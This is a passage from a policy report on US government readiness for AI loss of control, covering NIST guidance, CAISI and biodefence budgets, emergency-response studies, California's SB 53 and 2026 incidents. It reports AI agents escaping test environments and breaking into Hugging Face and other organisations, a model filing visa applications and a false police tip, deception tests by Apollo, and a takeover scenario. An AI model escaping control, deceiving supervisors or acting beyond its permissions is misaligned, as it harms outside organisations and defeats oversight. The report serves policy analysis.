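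- make sure the risk is under control before release
- watch for misuse afterwards
- tell the public what it has done

In the second draft, NIST added detail on two kinds of misuse, with one appendix on chemical and biological weapons and another on cyberattacks.

Some of this advice would also help against loss of control. Protecting a model from thieves may make it harder for the model to copy itself out, and waiting for test results before release gives a company more time to find faults of any kind. But the method starts by imagining a person with a harmful purpose and estimating how much the model would help them. When the harm begins with the model, there is no such person, so a company could follow every step without checking whether its model deceives the company's staff.

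Loss of control can also happen much earlier than misuse by outsiders, which a company can control mainly by deciding whether to release a model. A company can lose control of a model during training or testing, as in the example of the model that copied itself to an accounting firm's server. Companies also use new models for their own programming and research before selling them. Guidance on loss of control would need to cover the period before release in detail.

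NIST's document about misuse left out accidents, and its other guidance didn't fully cover them. Its general framework for managing AI risk, from January 2023, tells organisations to make their systems safe and to be able to shut them down. But its 2024 guide to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, lists twelve risks, including help with CBRN weapons, and has no separate entry for loss of control.

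NIST filled part of this gap in October 2026, when it published the practices on AI control incidents with the NSA and CISA. According to National Law Review, the practices say companies should assess the risks before they start a training run or an evaluation, and should expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around them. The practices also cover near misses, in which an agent nearly caused an incident. They are guidance for companies on preparing for loss of control, not a government test for it.

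The next guidance returned to measuring uplift, the help a model gives its user. In November CAISSI asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

### What private organisations tested instead

Companies ran some of the tests that the government did not. Anthropic's safety tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered autonomous behaviour as well as biology and cybersecurity. Companies also brought in private organisations to test their models, mainly METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI agents can do without help, and Apollo Research in London.

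Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, several months before AISI existed, METR's staff tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and obtain the money and computing power to keep running. They concluded that the version they examined could not do this effectively. METR later measured the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 considered whether the model might cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, surviving on its own outside the company's control, or sabotaging the company's work. METR thought all three were unlikely.

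Apollo Research concentrated on deception. In December 2024, the same month the two governments published their evaluation of o1, Apollo published tests of o1 and five other models. It gave each model a goal and put it in situations where deceiving its supervisors would help achieve that goal. Five of the six models, including o1, deceived them in at least one situation. The situations were artificial, and in many of them Apollo had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, so the results are stronger evidence that the models could deceive than that they naturally tended to. The two governments' report did not cover whether o1 might deceive its operators, so anyone who wanted to know had to rely on Apollo's results.

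In 2025 Apollo worked with OpenAI to train models not to act covertly. In their tests, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made the models behave better. The researchers could not say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

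METR and Apollo had no more power over the companies than AISI did. The Associated Press reports that the large AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can choose not to use them. Unlike private evaluators, a government tester can bring in staff from the intelligence agencies and use classified information about attacks on American companies. When METR or Apollo finds something alarming, no official is required to act on it.

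## Where did the money and staff go?

Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on AISI in fiscal year 2024, the institute's first. For fiscal year 2023, President Biden had requested about $11.3 billion for biodefence. Most of the biodefence money had nothing to do with AI, so the gap between these figures greatly exaggerates the difference in how the government treated the two AI risks. But when a new problem came up, officials could use the people and laboratories that the older budgets paid for.

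### Budgets from 2023 to 2026

The table gives amounts in millions of dollars by fiscal year. A federal fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2024 began a month before the government announced AISI. The President requests money, Congress enacts a sum that may be quite different, and agencies then obligate it by committing it to salaries, contracts or grants. A dash means the table has no figure, not that the government spent nothing.

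| Programme | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All biodefence | 11,273 requested | – | – | – |
| Health department's preparedness office (ASPR) | 3,630 provided | 4,300 requested; 3,630 provided | 3,770 requested | – |
| Chemical and Biological Defense Program, six budget lines only | 1,016 actual | 1,076 enacted or actual | 782 requested for four lines; 316 enacted for two | 67 requested for one line |
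| Homeland Security biodefence, including the CWMD Office's share | 355 requested | – | – | – |
| AI work at the Energy Department's nuclear agency | – | – | 37 requested | – |
| All AI work at NIST | – | – | 83 requested; 51 enacted; 38 obligated | 56 enacted; 70 in expected obligations |
| AISI, later CAISI | Did not exist | Up to 10 enacted | Up to 10 enacted | Up to 10 enacted |
| Research grants on AI, NIST only | – | – | 14 requested, for all AI topics | – |

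The biodefence total comes from the *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) by OMB, the White House budget office, which covers 16 departments and agencies. The report gives an enacted total for 2022 of $12.1 billion. Both totals leave out classified work and emergency money for Covid-19. The health figures are from ASPR's *FY 2024 President's Request* and *FY 2025 President's Request*.

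The military figures are incomplete because the six lines in the table cover only part of the program. They come from HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program* and its companion pages, which reproduce Pentagon budget data. "Actual" is the Pentagon's label for a completed year. The largest increase among the six was for demonstrating and validating new equipment, from $246.5 million in 2023 to $316.9 million in 2024. According to HigherGov, the program's plans for 2026 do include AI, but as a research tool that scientists would use to discover new materials.

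The table also has no total for the CWMD Office alone, so it understates what the established programmes had. Later figures for the office would be hard to compare with earlier ones because OMB moved some of the office's money into the account that pays for the Secretary's office in the 2026 request. MeriTalk reports that the whole department then ran on temporary funding from October 2025 into the following spring, which adds to the difficulty. The office did have some money for 2026, since OMB (2026) lists funds for its research account under Public Law 119-86.

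The only figure for the Energy Department's AI work is the $37 million requested for the National Nuclear Security Administration in the President's FY25 budget. *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, welcomed the request as a step towards AI safety. The figure does not show how much Congress provided, or how much of that went to testing AI models.

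### What AISI asked for and received

The Biden administration tried to get more money for AISI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) requested an extra $47.7 million and 44 positions for AI, on top of $35 million and 28 positions. With the increase, NIST expected to evaluate three AI benchmarks on new test facilities in 2025, rising to twelve in 2029, compared with none in any year without it.

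NIST did not say how much of the increase was for AISI and how much was for its other AI work. Without that breakdown, the Center for AI Policy described about $50 million as money for the institute, while *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, from the think tank IAPS, counted $65 million for AI across the whole Commerce Department.

Congress never passed a normal budget for 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* explains that a full-year stopgap law kept most accounts in this part of the budget at their 2024 level. AISI's funding did not change. In a May 2025 letter, Public Knowledge (2025), a technology policy campaign group, noted that existing law allowed NIST to use up to $10 million a year to run the institute. President Trump's first budget request, in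 NIST's *FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), contained no increase for any NIST programme.

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the congressional agreement for 2026, which gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement but "up to" $10 million for CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could have spent less on CAISI and still followed the agreement.

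CAISI also received a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps agencies replace old computer systems. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including money from the loan. The General Services Administration runs the fund, and NIST's accounts show a $4.3 million transfer from that agency in 2025 for IT modernisation. This may have been the first part of the loan, though NIST does not label it that way.

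In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the Trump administration asked for an increase from $11 million to $27 million. Gates and Szakal (2026) give the higher figure as $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*. NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. It wanted to test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, study Chinese models and track the progress of AI, but it did not mention AI systems escaping their operators' control.

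### How many people worked on each risk

Staffing figures are even less complete than budget figures. ASPR had the equivalent of 1,246 full-time employees in 2023 and 1,270 in 2024, and asked for 1,463 in 2025. NIST had 67 for all its AI work in 2025 and expected 82 in 2026. The NIST figures include people who work on general AI standards, and its budget does not list CAISI's staff separately.

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, so $10 million would pay for at most about 28 people and leave almost nothing for computing or outside contracts.

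In its 2027 request, NIST asked for 34 new positions, including five scientists to evaluate AI models and two senior specialists in cyberattacks. None of the job titles refers to the control of AI systems, although the evaluators and AI researchers could have worked on it.

### Biodefence compared with AISI

The $11.3 billion biodefence request for 2023 was about 1,130 times AISI's $10 million, and the $12.1 billion that Congress enacted for 2022 was about 1,200 times that amount. The budgets are from different years because OMB's figures stop before AISI opened, but a year or two of budget changes would not change the scale of the difference.

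This ratio is misleading because the country would need most of its biodefence spending even without AI. More than half of the 2023 request, $5.9 billion, was for preparedness. Another $1.2 billion went to the US Agency for International Development, which worked abroad, and $593 million to the Agriculture Department. The 2022 total was higher partly because the health department was dealing with the Omicron wave of Covid-19.

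The total is also partly an estimate, because many programmes serve several purposes and the departments had to judge what share of each counted as biodefence. OMB could not assign $2.9 billion of the request to any of its categories.

Even the money for drugs and vaccines is mostly for other dangers. ASPR (2026) forecast the government's five-year funding needs for medical countermeasures. About 65% of the total was for emerging diseases and products that work against many threats, and pandemic influenza accounted for more than any other single threat. Some of these products would help after an AI-assisted attack, but that is not the main reason for buying them.

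The ratio is much smaller for work closer to the problem. OMB put $200 million of the 2023 request under "threat awareness", the category nearest to judging how AI might help an attacker. That is 20 times AISI's limit. The FBI's share of biodefence was $79 million, or eight times the limit. Both sums pay for the kind of people who would assess a warning about a chatbot, though neither is for AI.

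The two fields also have different costs. Vaccine stockpiles are expensive and expire, whereas testing an AI model mainly takes skilled people and computing power. The government could therefore take both risks equally seriously and still spend far more on the biological one.

### AI-related biological risk compared with AI control

A fairer comparison would include only the money for AI-related biological risk and the money for AI control, but neither has its own line in these budgets. The CWMD Office used its own experts for its 2024 report on AI and CBRN weapons, so much of the cost is probably included in ordinary salaries. NIST's budget request for CAISI combines biological, chemical and cyber testing. We therefore cannot calculate the true ratio, but we can see how it changes under different assumptions.

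AISI's joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 both covered biology, cyberattacks and AI development. The AI development tests were the closest to a test for loss of control. If AISI divided its $10 million equally between the three subjects, each would have received about $3.3 million. If the CWMD Office also had ten people work full-time on its report for six months, at IFP's rate of $350,000 per person per year, that would add $1.75 million to biology. Biology's total would then be about $5.1 million, about 1.5 times the amount for AI development.

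Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Biological risk | AI control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI split its money equally, and the CWMD Office used ten people for six months | $5.1 million | $3.3 million | About 1.5 to 1 |
| The same, but the nuclear agency received its full $37 million and spent it all on biology | $42.1 million | $3.3 million | About 13 to 1 |
| The same as the first, but tests of AI development do not count as work on control | $5.1 million | Nothing | None |

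The second case gives far too much weight to biology, since the nuclear agency's main task was nuclear risk. The third case is defensible, because the tests of AI development measured engineering skill.

The calculation leaves out research grants, which could change the result in the other direction. The National Science Foundation and DARPA both fund AI safety research, and a few large grants could exceed everything AISI spent on any one subject. Such grants would narrow the gap in research, but their recipients could not test an unreleased model on the government's behalf.

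The budgets show that work on AI-related biological risk could draw on a much larger pool of existing staff and facilities than work on AI control could. They do not show that the government spent a thousand times as much on it, since the difference in new money may have been only a few million dollars.

### How an existing budget takes on new work

A large programme can take on an unfunded task much more easily than a small one. Moving 1% of ASPR's 2024 workforce to a new problem would have provided about 13 people, while 1% of NIST's AI staff in 2025 was less than one person.

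Biological testing is also cheaper for CAISI because other departments already pay the salaries of specialists who can help. IFP expects CAISI to develop some tests for weapons risks with Homeland Security or the Energy Department, and says that sharing the work could reduce the number of staff CAISI needs. For work on AI control, however, CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

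An established account may also have money left over from earlier years. OpenOMB's *Research and Development*, which reproduces a White House budget file, shows that the CWMD Office's research account carried forward $29.0 million, nearly three times AISI's yearly limit. Managers could spend it only for certain purposes, but a study of how AI affects weapons detection might well have qualified.

The nuclear weapons laboratories are already cleared for secret work. Private contractors run them for the Energy Department under long-term agreements, so the department can assign them a new study without choosing a new contractor. A new office has to write its requirements, invite bids and find a building before it can begin testing.

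The Commerce Department has no comparable laboratory for AI. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal by scientists and policy specialists, calls for one to be set up as a federally funded research and development centre, the legal form the weapons laboratories have. FAS sees CAISI as a base of expertise, but argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the work.

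Established programmes also benefit from being familiar to Congress. House and Senate appropriations subcommittees write the spending bills each year and often have to approve an agency's plan to move money during the year. Their staff can compare a new request with years of past budgets. An official who wants to add AI to a biodefence programme can describe it as a small change to something the subcommittees already fund.

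NIST had an appropriations subcommittee too, and its members knew the agency well. But they also handled funding for the Justice Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation, and AISI had no results to show them. A request for AISI looked like a new programme in a bill that already had to fund many others.

Paying for AI work from existing budgets also has disadvantages. Staff have to set aside other work, and a manager may prefer the parts of a new problem that resemble the programme's usual work. Other officials can also take the money. For example, Homeland Security planned to move about $3 million from the research account of its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office to the Coast Guard, according to OpenOMB.

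### What AISI lacked

AISI was small, but it was part of NIST, a large agency. NIST's main laboratory account was $857 million in 2025, and IFP thinks managers can redirect roughly 70% of it. They could have used some of that money to give AISI far more than $10 million, or assigned AISI more people from NIST's computer science laboratory.

AISI was trying to grow while NIST, the agency it belonged to, was shrinking. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that Congress cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10% in the year AISI started. According to AIP's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024), NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee that the agency had frozen hiring, taken fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and reduced some programmes.

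AISI's staff were also easy to dismiss. New federal employees have fewer protections during their probationary period, usually one or two years. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) explains that most AISI staff were still on probation because the institute was new, just as the Trump administration was dismissing probationary employees across the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in February that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including staff at AISI, but it does not show how many AISI actually lost.

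The Commerce Department made more layoffs that October, including some at NIST. Axios cites a White House budget office count of about 600 people across the department and a Commerce official's count of about 440. A judge temporarily blocked the dismissals.

Established agencies also lost staff in 2025. Feller (2025), in *Moving Backward on Biodefense?*, reports that the administration cut the CDC's workforce by 25%. This may have done serious damage, but an agency that size can still have several experts on most subjects after such a cut. At an institute with perhaps thirty people, a few departures could leave nobody who knew how to run a particular test.

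A shortage of money cannot fully explain AISI's limits. Congress provided $51.0 million for NIST's AI work in 2025, but NIST obligated only $38.2 million. The remaining $12.8 million was more than AISI's yearly limit. NIST does not explain the gap or say how much of it belonged to CAISI. Uncertainty about staff may be one reason, because an agency that may soon dismiss people is unlikely to hire more. NIST planned to catch up in 2026 by obligating $70.0 million, although its new appropriation was $56.0 million.

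IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $26 million a year for a basic version of the work in the AI Action Plan, and $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter, for all of it. The larger budget would pay for hiring AI experts, developing and running tests, and sharing the results with industry and other governments. It is based on the Action Plan's priorities, so an agency that also had to prepare for a loss of control might need more.

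IFP also suggests quicker remedies, such as other agencies paying CAISI for tests or lending it staff, but warns that these would not be enough even for the basic version. These arrangements would also help some subjects more than others. Homeland Security might pay for a test of biological risk because the result would help with its own work, but no department had a similar reason to buy a test for loss of control.

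By July 2026, members of both parties wanted to give CAISI more money. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered an amendment to a bill to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment. Obernolte said he withdrew it because it was not yet possible to know exactly what CAISI would need.

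## Who would respond to an AI system out of control?

Federal plans assign FEMA, the disaster agency, to coordinate relief after a hurricane. The government's annex on biological incidents likewise assigns a coordinator for an epidemic. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have asked what would happen if the emergency were an AI system out of control. A series of real incidents in 2026 provided part of the answer.

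### Rehearsing the emergency on paper

Wasil and colleagues studied the question by imagining emergencies and asking how the federal government would cope. For each one, they described a threat, wrote a plausible scenario, listed how officials could detect it and respond, and looked for gaps. Planners often use this method when they have no past cases to learn from, but the results depend on the quality of the scenarios. These scenarios rest on five assumptions, including that AI systems could greatly speed up AI research and that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. Wasil and colleagues accept that some of the threats become much less likely if all five assumptions are false.

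In the loss-of-control story, a company's newest model makes its AI research about ten times faster. Tests suggest that the model can tell when it is being tested, is close to being able to deceive its supervisors reliably, and can find flaws in the software that confines it. The safety staff ask for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful competitor might overtake them. The model then designs many of its own safeguards, which the staff cannot fully check. Within days or months it becomes more capable than any human scientist, and it persuades the company to give it more computing power.

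The story ends with the model taking over, though Wasil and colleagues call their particular version of the ending quite unlikely. The earlier part is more useful for planning. They argue that the government would have to step in before the research sped up. In the first 48 hours, they say, it should stop work on the model, secure its weights and bring together experts on AI and national security. Stopping the work would require the authority to give orders to a private company, which no agency clearly had.

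In the biological scenario, a company publishes a model's weights after its own tests show that the safeguards work. Within a few months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and people start using the model to help them make weapons. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the study focuses on preventing the release.

In both stories, the government has no good way to deal with the model itself once things have gone wrong. But in the biological story the attacker still has to obtain materials and make the weapon, which gives the FBI and the health agencies more chances to act. In the other story the model is the attacker, and the agencies have no similar chance until it causes a kind of harm that they already handle.

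The stories also differ in how much officials know at the start. In the biological story, about 20 scientists at the AI Safety Institute are studying weapons threats, and national security officials have had several briefings. In the loss-of-control story, officials have heard of the danger but give it a low priority. Wasil and colleagues made up both details, so they are not evidence, but they fit what the government was testing in 2024.

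The study found weaknesses in detection, escalation and response. Not every danger had to be reported, and a warning could stall with an official who did not know whom to tell. Even if a warning reached the right person in time, officials had no plan for many of these scenarios, which they had only recently begun to think about.

To close the first two gaps, the study suggests having officials regularly interview staff at AI companies and having specialists answer at least one government tip line. It also proposes placing inspectors inside the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. To close the third, it recommends written plans with agreed triggers, and drills to test the plans.

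Wasil and colleagues also found no mention of AI risks in the National Preparedness Report, in which FEMA reviews how ready the country is for its worst threats. The report is part of a process in which officials identify the realistic threats that would be hardest to manage, estimate the damage they would do and work out what the country would need to cope. Officials then set targets and measure how far short the country falls. If a threat is missing from the list, they set no target for it and so measure no shortfall. Emergency power and medical care would help after any disaster, but none of the general preparations would help anyone find and stop an AI system.

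### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress had already asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to consider disasters on this scale. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies".

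The act does not mention AI by name, but the word "accidental" makes it broad enough to cover an AI system that causes a catastrophe nobody intended. The act therefore instructed the government to study loss of control almost a year before the 2023 executive order.

The act told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment with officials from 16 departments, agencies and White House offices, including the national security adviser, the director of the FBI and the head of NIST. Their report had to estimate the likelihood and consequences of such catastrophes over the next 30 years, forecast whether the risk would rise or fall in the next ten, and recommend any new laws. After the first report, the act required a new one only every ten years, which is a reasonable interval for supervolcanoes but a very long one for AI. The first was due within a year,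 and the second is due in December 2033.

DHS and FEMA asked a research centre that RAND runs for DHS to do the analysis. RAND (2024) covered six dangers: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its chapter on AI considers how the technology could contribute to other catastrophes, including nuclear war and pandemics. It also considers "global human disempowerment", the outcome closest to a permanent loss of control. RAND concluded that overall catastrophic risk had been rising in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

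The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center's *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, a summary of the same assessment, recommends that the government draw up plans once its assessments have adequate evidence behind them. This works well for asteroids, which astronomers can count and track. But most of the evidence on loss of control in 2024 came from artificial tests, so an official could follow this advice and still put off planning. CNAS, by contrast, argues that waiting for full evidence is inadequate for many AI risks because effective protections take time to develop.

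Congress did order one kind of plan regardless of what the evidence showed. The U.S. Code requires DHS to add an annex to each of the federal government's main emergency plans, with a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe. The planners had to assume that several kinds of infrastructure had failed, that state and local governments could barely function, and that the armed forces were too busy to help much. Within a year of the annex's completion, FEMA had to lead an exercise to test the strategy.

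Such an annex could save many lives after an AI disaster, because people would need food, water and medical care whatever the cause. But it deals with the effects on the public, and the act does not ask anyone to plan how to contain the AI system responsible. The act has DHS study the risk but gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports, which left DHS without the power to reduce the risk.

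### Deciding when an emergency has begun

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate one. A late decision could be dangerous, because containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues tried to provide a threshold by borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, whose analysts list the signs of an approaching attack in advance and then watch for them. The signs here include deceiving people, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources without permission and gradually losing alignment during use. There are seven in all, which feed into a scale like the ones governments use for terrorist threats:

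| Level | What observers would see |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, measurable harm, or three or more signs in one case |
| 5 | Failed controls, ineffective remedies and harm on a large scale |

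The scale gives officials a common language, which they seem to need. In two exercises, the same institute found a wide gap between specialists' and policymakers' understanding of what a loss of control would involve. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in use everywhere, and may act faster than people can respond. They do not say which level the world has reached. Terrorism alerts work partly because a particular office sets the level and others have to act on it.

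Stix and colleagues focus on steps that do not depend on reading such signs correctly. Researchers still understand little about which abilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control, but an organisation can decide where it uses an AI system, which tools the system can reach and what it may do with them. For example, a company that wants an agent to check invoices can let it read the accounts without letting it make payments. These limits would also help against an ordinary malfunction, which Stix and colleagues think would remain possible even if researchers solved alignment. However, companies face commercial pressure to loosen the limits, since an agent with more access can do more useful work.

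Gruetzemacher considers only catastrophic cases in which people have already lost control, and divides them into accidental and adversarial ones. An accidental loss of control might happen when many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. In an adversarial one, an AI system deliberately works to undermine human control and will adapt to whatever responders do.

For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, automatic mechanisms that stop the process and allow a quick restart, like the rules that halt trading when the stock market falls. Companies and regulators could install these now with fairly little political difficulty. For an adversarial system, he recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures. Responders might begin by isolating particular machines, then cut off networks and computing power, and in the worst case shut down electricity supplies, despite the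 deaths this could cause. They should not restore anything until they have removed the threat, because the system might have left dormant copies of itself elsewhere.

Only the highest levels of government could authorise the more severe measures, and only if officials had prepared for them. Gruetzemacher therefore wants the country to make its supplies of food, medicine and power more secure so that it could better survive a shutdown, partly because leaders would then be less afraid to order one. His framework leaves out how to detect and confirm a loss of control, though he considers both crucial and very difficult.

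CNAS also recommends that AI companies help CISA update its instructions for responding to cyber incidents, that officials and companies regularly practise responding together, and that the government set up a way to review each incident and learn from it. It argues that these steps would protect the industry too, because a badly handled disaster could turn the public against AI, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power.

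### California's reporting law

California was the first state to put part of this into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the California Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 executive order.

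A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The public can also report incidents.

The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

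- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

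The third kind explicitly covers loss of control, but only after someone has been hurt. An AI system could copy itself to outside servers and run there for months without qualifying. The fourth kind requires no harm, so it could give an early warning. But it excludes deception in a test the developer designed to bring out that behaviour.

The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but cannot order a company to shut down a model. It can pass them to the federal government, but the state cannot decide which federal office should read them. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has reported a particular incident.

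Even so, the law assigned a named office to receive reports about loss of control and set a deadline and a penalty, which no federal law did.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. CNAS calls this the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and hacking into an outside organisation. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, moved to contain them, and told the public the next day.

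The victim therefore knew about the incident before the company whose agents caused it. This is a problem for the proposals of Wasil and colleagues, who expect employees of AI companies to be among the first to notice danger. Interviews and tip lines would not have helped during the week after the attack, because the company's employees did not yet know about it.

No general federal law required OpenAI to inform the government, since CISA's rules on reporting cyber incidents were not yet in force. California's law might have required a report. The incident did not qualify as a loss of control under that law, because nobody is known to have been hurt, but a lawyer could argue that it involved deceptive evasion of OpenAI's controls. If it did, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

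Several federal officials asked questions in the following months, but none publicly led the response. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. A senator can demand documents and question executives in public, which may lead to new laws, but cannot direct the response to an incident.

The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, an official there confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so it cannot have been a response to that disclosure. State authorities went further: Alabama issued a subpoena, and California then filed a lawsuit.

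The fullest public explanations came from OpenAI and two private organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how their test was scored. OpenAI had no obligation to let METR in, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board, which does this sort of work after an air crash, has a legal right to the evidence.

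OpenAI also decided how to prevent a repeat. It paused some of the training of its newest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. The pause was probably a sensible precaution, but no federal agency ordered it or had to approve resuming the training.

The case also shows that Gruetzemacher's two kinds of response would be hard to apply. Hundreds of agents acting together without instructions looks like his accidental type, in which systems coordinate in ways nobody planned, but an organised attack on another company looks more like the work of an adversary. METR gave its account of the agents' apparent purpose six weeks after the attack, but anyone trying to contain the agents would have had to choose a response within hours.

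### Anthropic's disclosures

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth such incident in September. Here too, the company had no general federal duty to disclose the incidents, and no federal agency publicly took charge.

Anthropic then found less serious incidents by reviewing old records. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion article that quotes the company's report at length, explains that Anthropic began the review in July with its cyber tests and later extended it to other tests in which a model could have reached the internet. By October the company had found models interacting with real websites in ways it had not intended, but nothing else as severe as the break-ins.

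Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Anthropic's agents, acting on their own, had tried to gain access to a range of US government websites. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 applications for temporary US visas through a public form on the State Department's website. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the last to May 2026.

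Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on Thursday 8 October 2026, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A department official said that the department had processed none of them and that its systems were not compromised. But for about 14 months, neither the company nor the department seems to have realised that an AI model had sent the first 19. The delay suggests that an agent could do something more serious on a government website without anyone noticing.

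PJ Media also describes a test on 18 July 2026 in which a Claude model came across a website with a request for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model submitted a made-up tip, which a spam filter stopped before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted. The company said the model appeared to be producing example content for its task and had not been trying to mislead anyone.

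Anthropic published its report on Friday 9 October. The same day, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, declared that AI companies must disclose such incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. It called the process "not optional" and a national security obligation. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted the declaration, which was the task force's first "action".

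For the first time, a federal body had publicly taken charge of an incident in which an AI system acted on its own. It did so the day after the State Department heard from Anthropic, which is fast by government standards. But Aydogan notes that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. A White House body cannot create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one. In the same month, the voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA let companies choose whether to share details of AI control incidents. A company's lawyers could reasonably have concluded from both documents that reporting was still optional.

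| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Duty to report | Federal body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | The public, from Hugging Face on 16 July and from OpenAI on 21 July | No general federal duty; California's law possibly applied | None publicly |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April 2026 | The public, on 30 July | No general federal duty | None publicly |
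| An Anthropic model applied for visas | August 2025 and May 2026 | The State Department, on 8 October 2026 | No general federal duty | Super Intelligence Force, from 9 October |
| An Anthropic model sent a false murder tip | 18 July 2026 | Philadelphia police, on 7 October | No general federal duty | None publicly for the tip itself |

These incidents bear out much of what Wasil and colleagues feared in 2024. Detection was the weakest point, because OpenAI and Anthropic often did not know what their own models had done. Wasil and colleagues had worried about detection for a different reason, that companies would notice a danger and not report it. A duty to report within 72 hours or 15 days of discovery would have made little difference to the visa applications, because Anthropic took so long to discover them. Requiring companies to check their test records regularly might have helped more.

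Escalation worked better in October than in July because the White House by then had a task force that could take up the matter. The response was the least impressive part, since in every case the government issued a statement or asked questions and left any containment to the company whose model it was. This was enough in 2026 because the companies cooperated and still had access to their models.

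### Whether these were losses of control

The answer depends on the definition, as it did for the coding agent that deleted a database. The table applies the main definitions to the most serious incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, and to a much milder one, the visa applications.

| Definition | Hugging Face | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill: the system acts contrary to its instructions | Yes | Yes |
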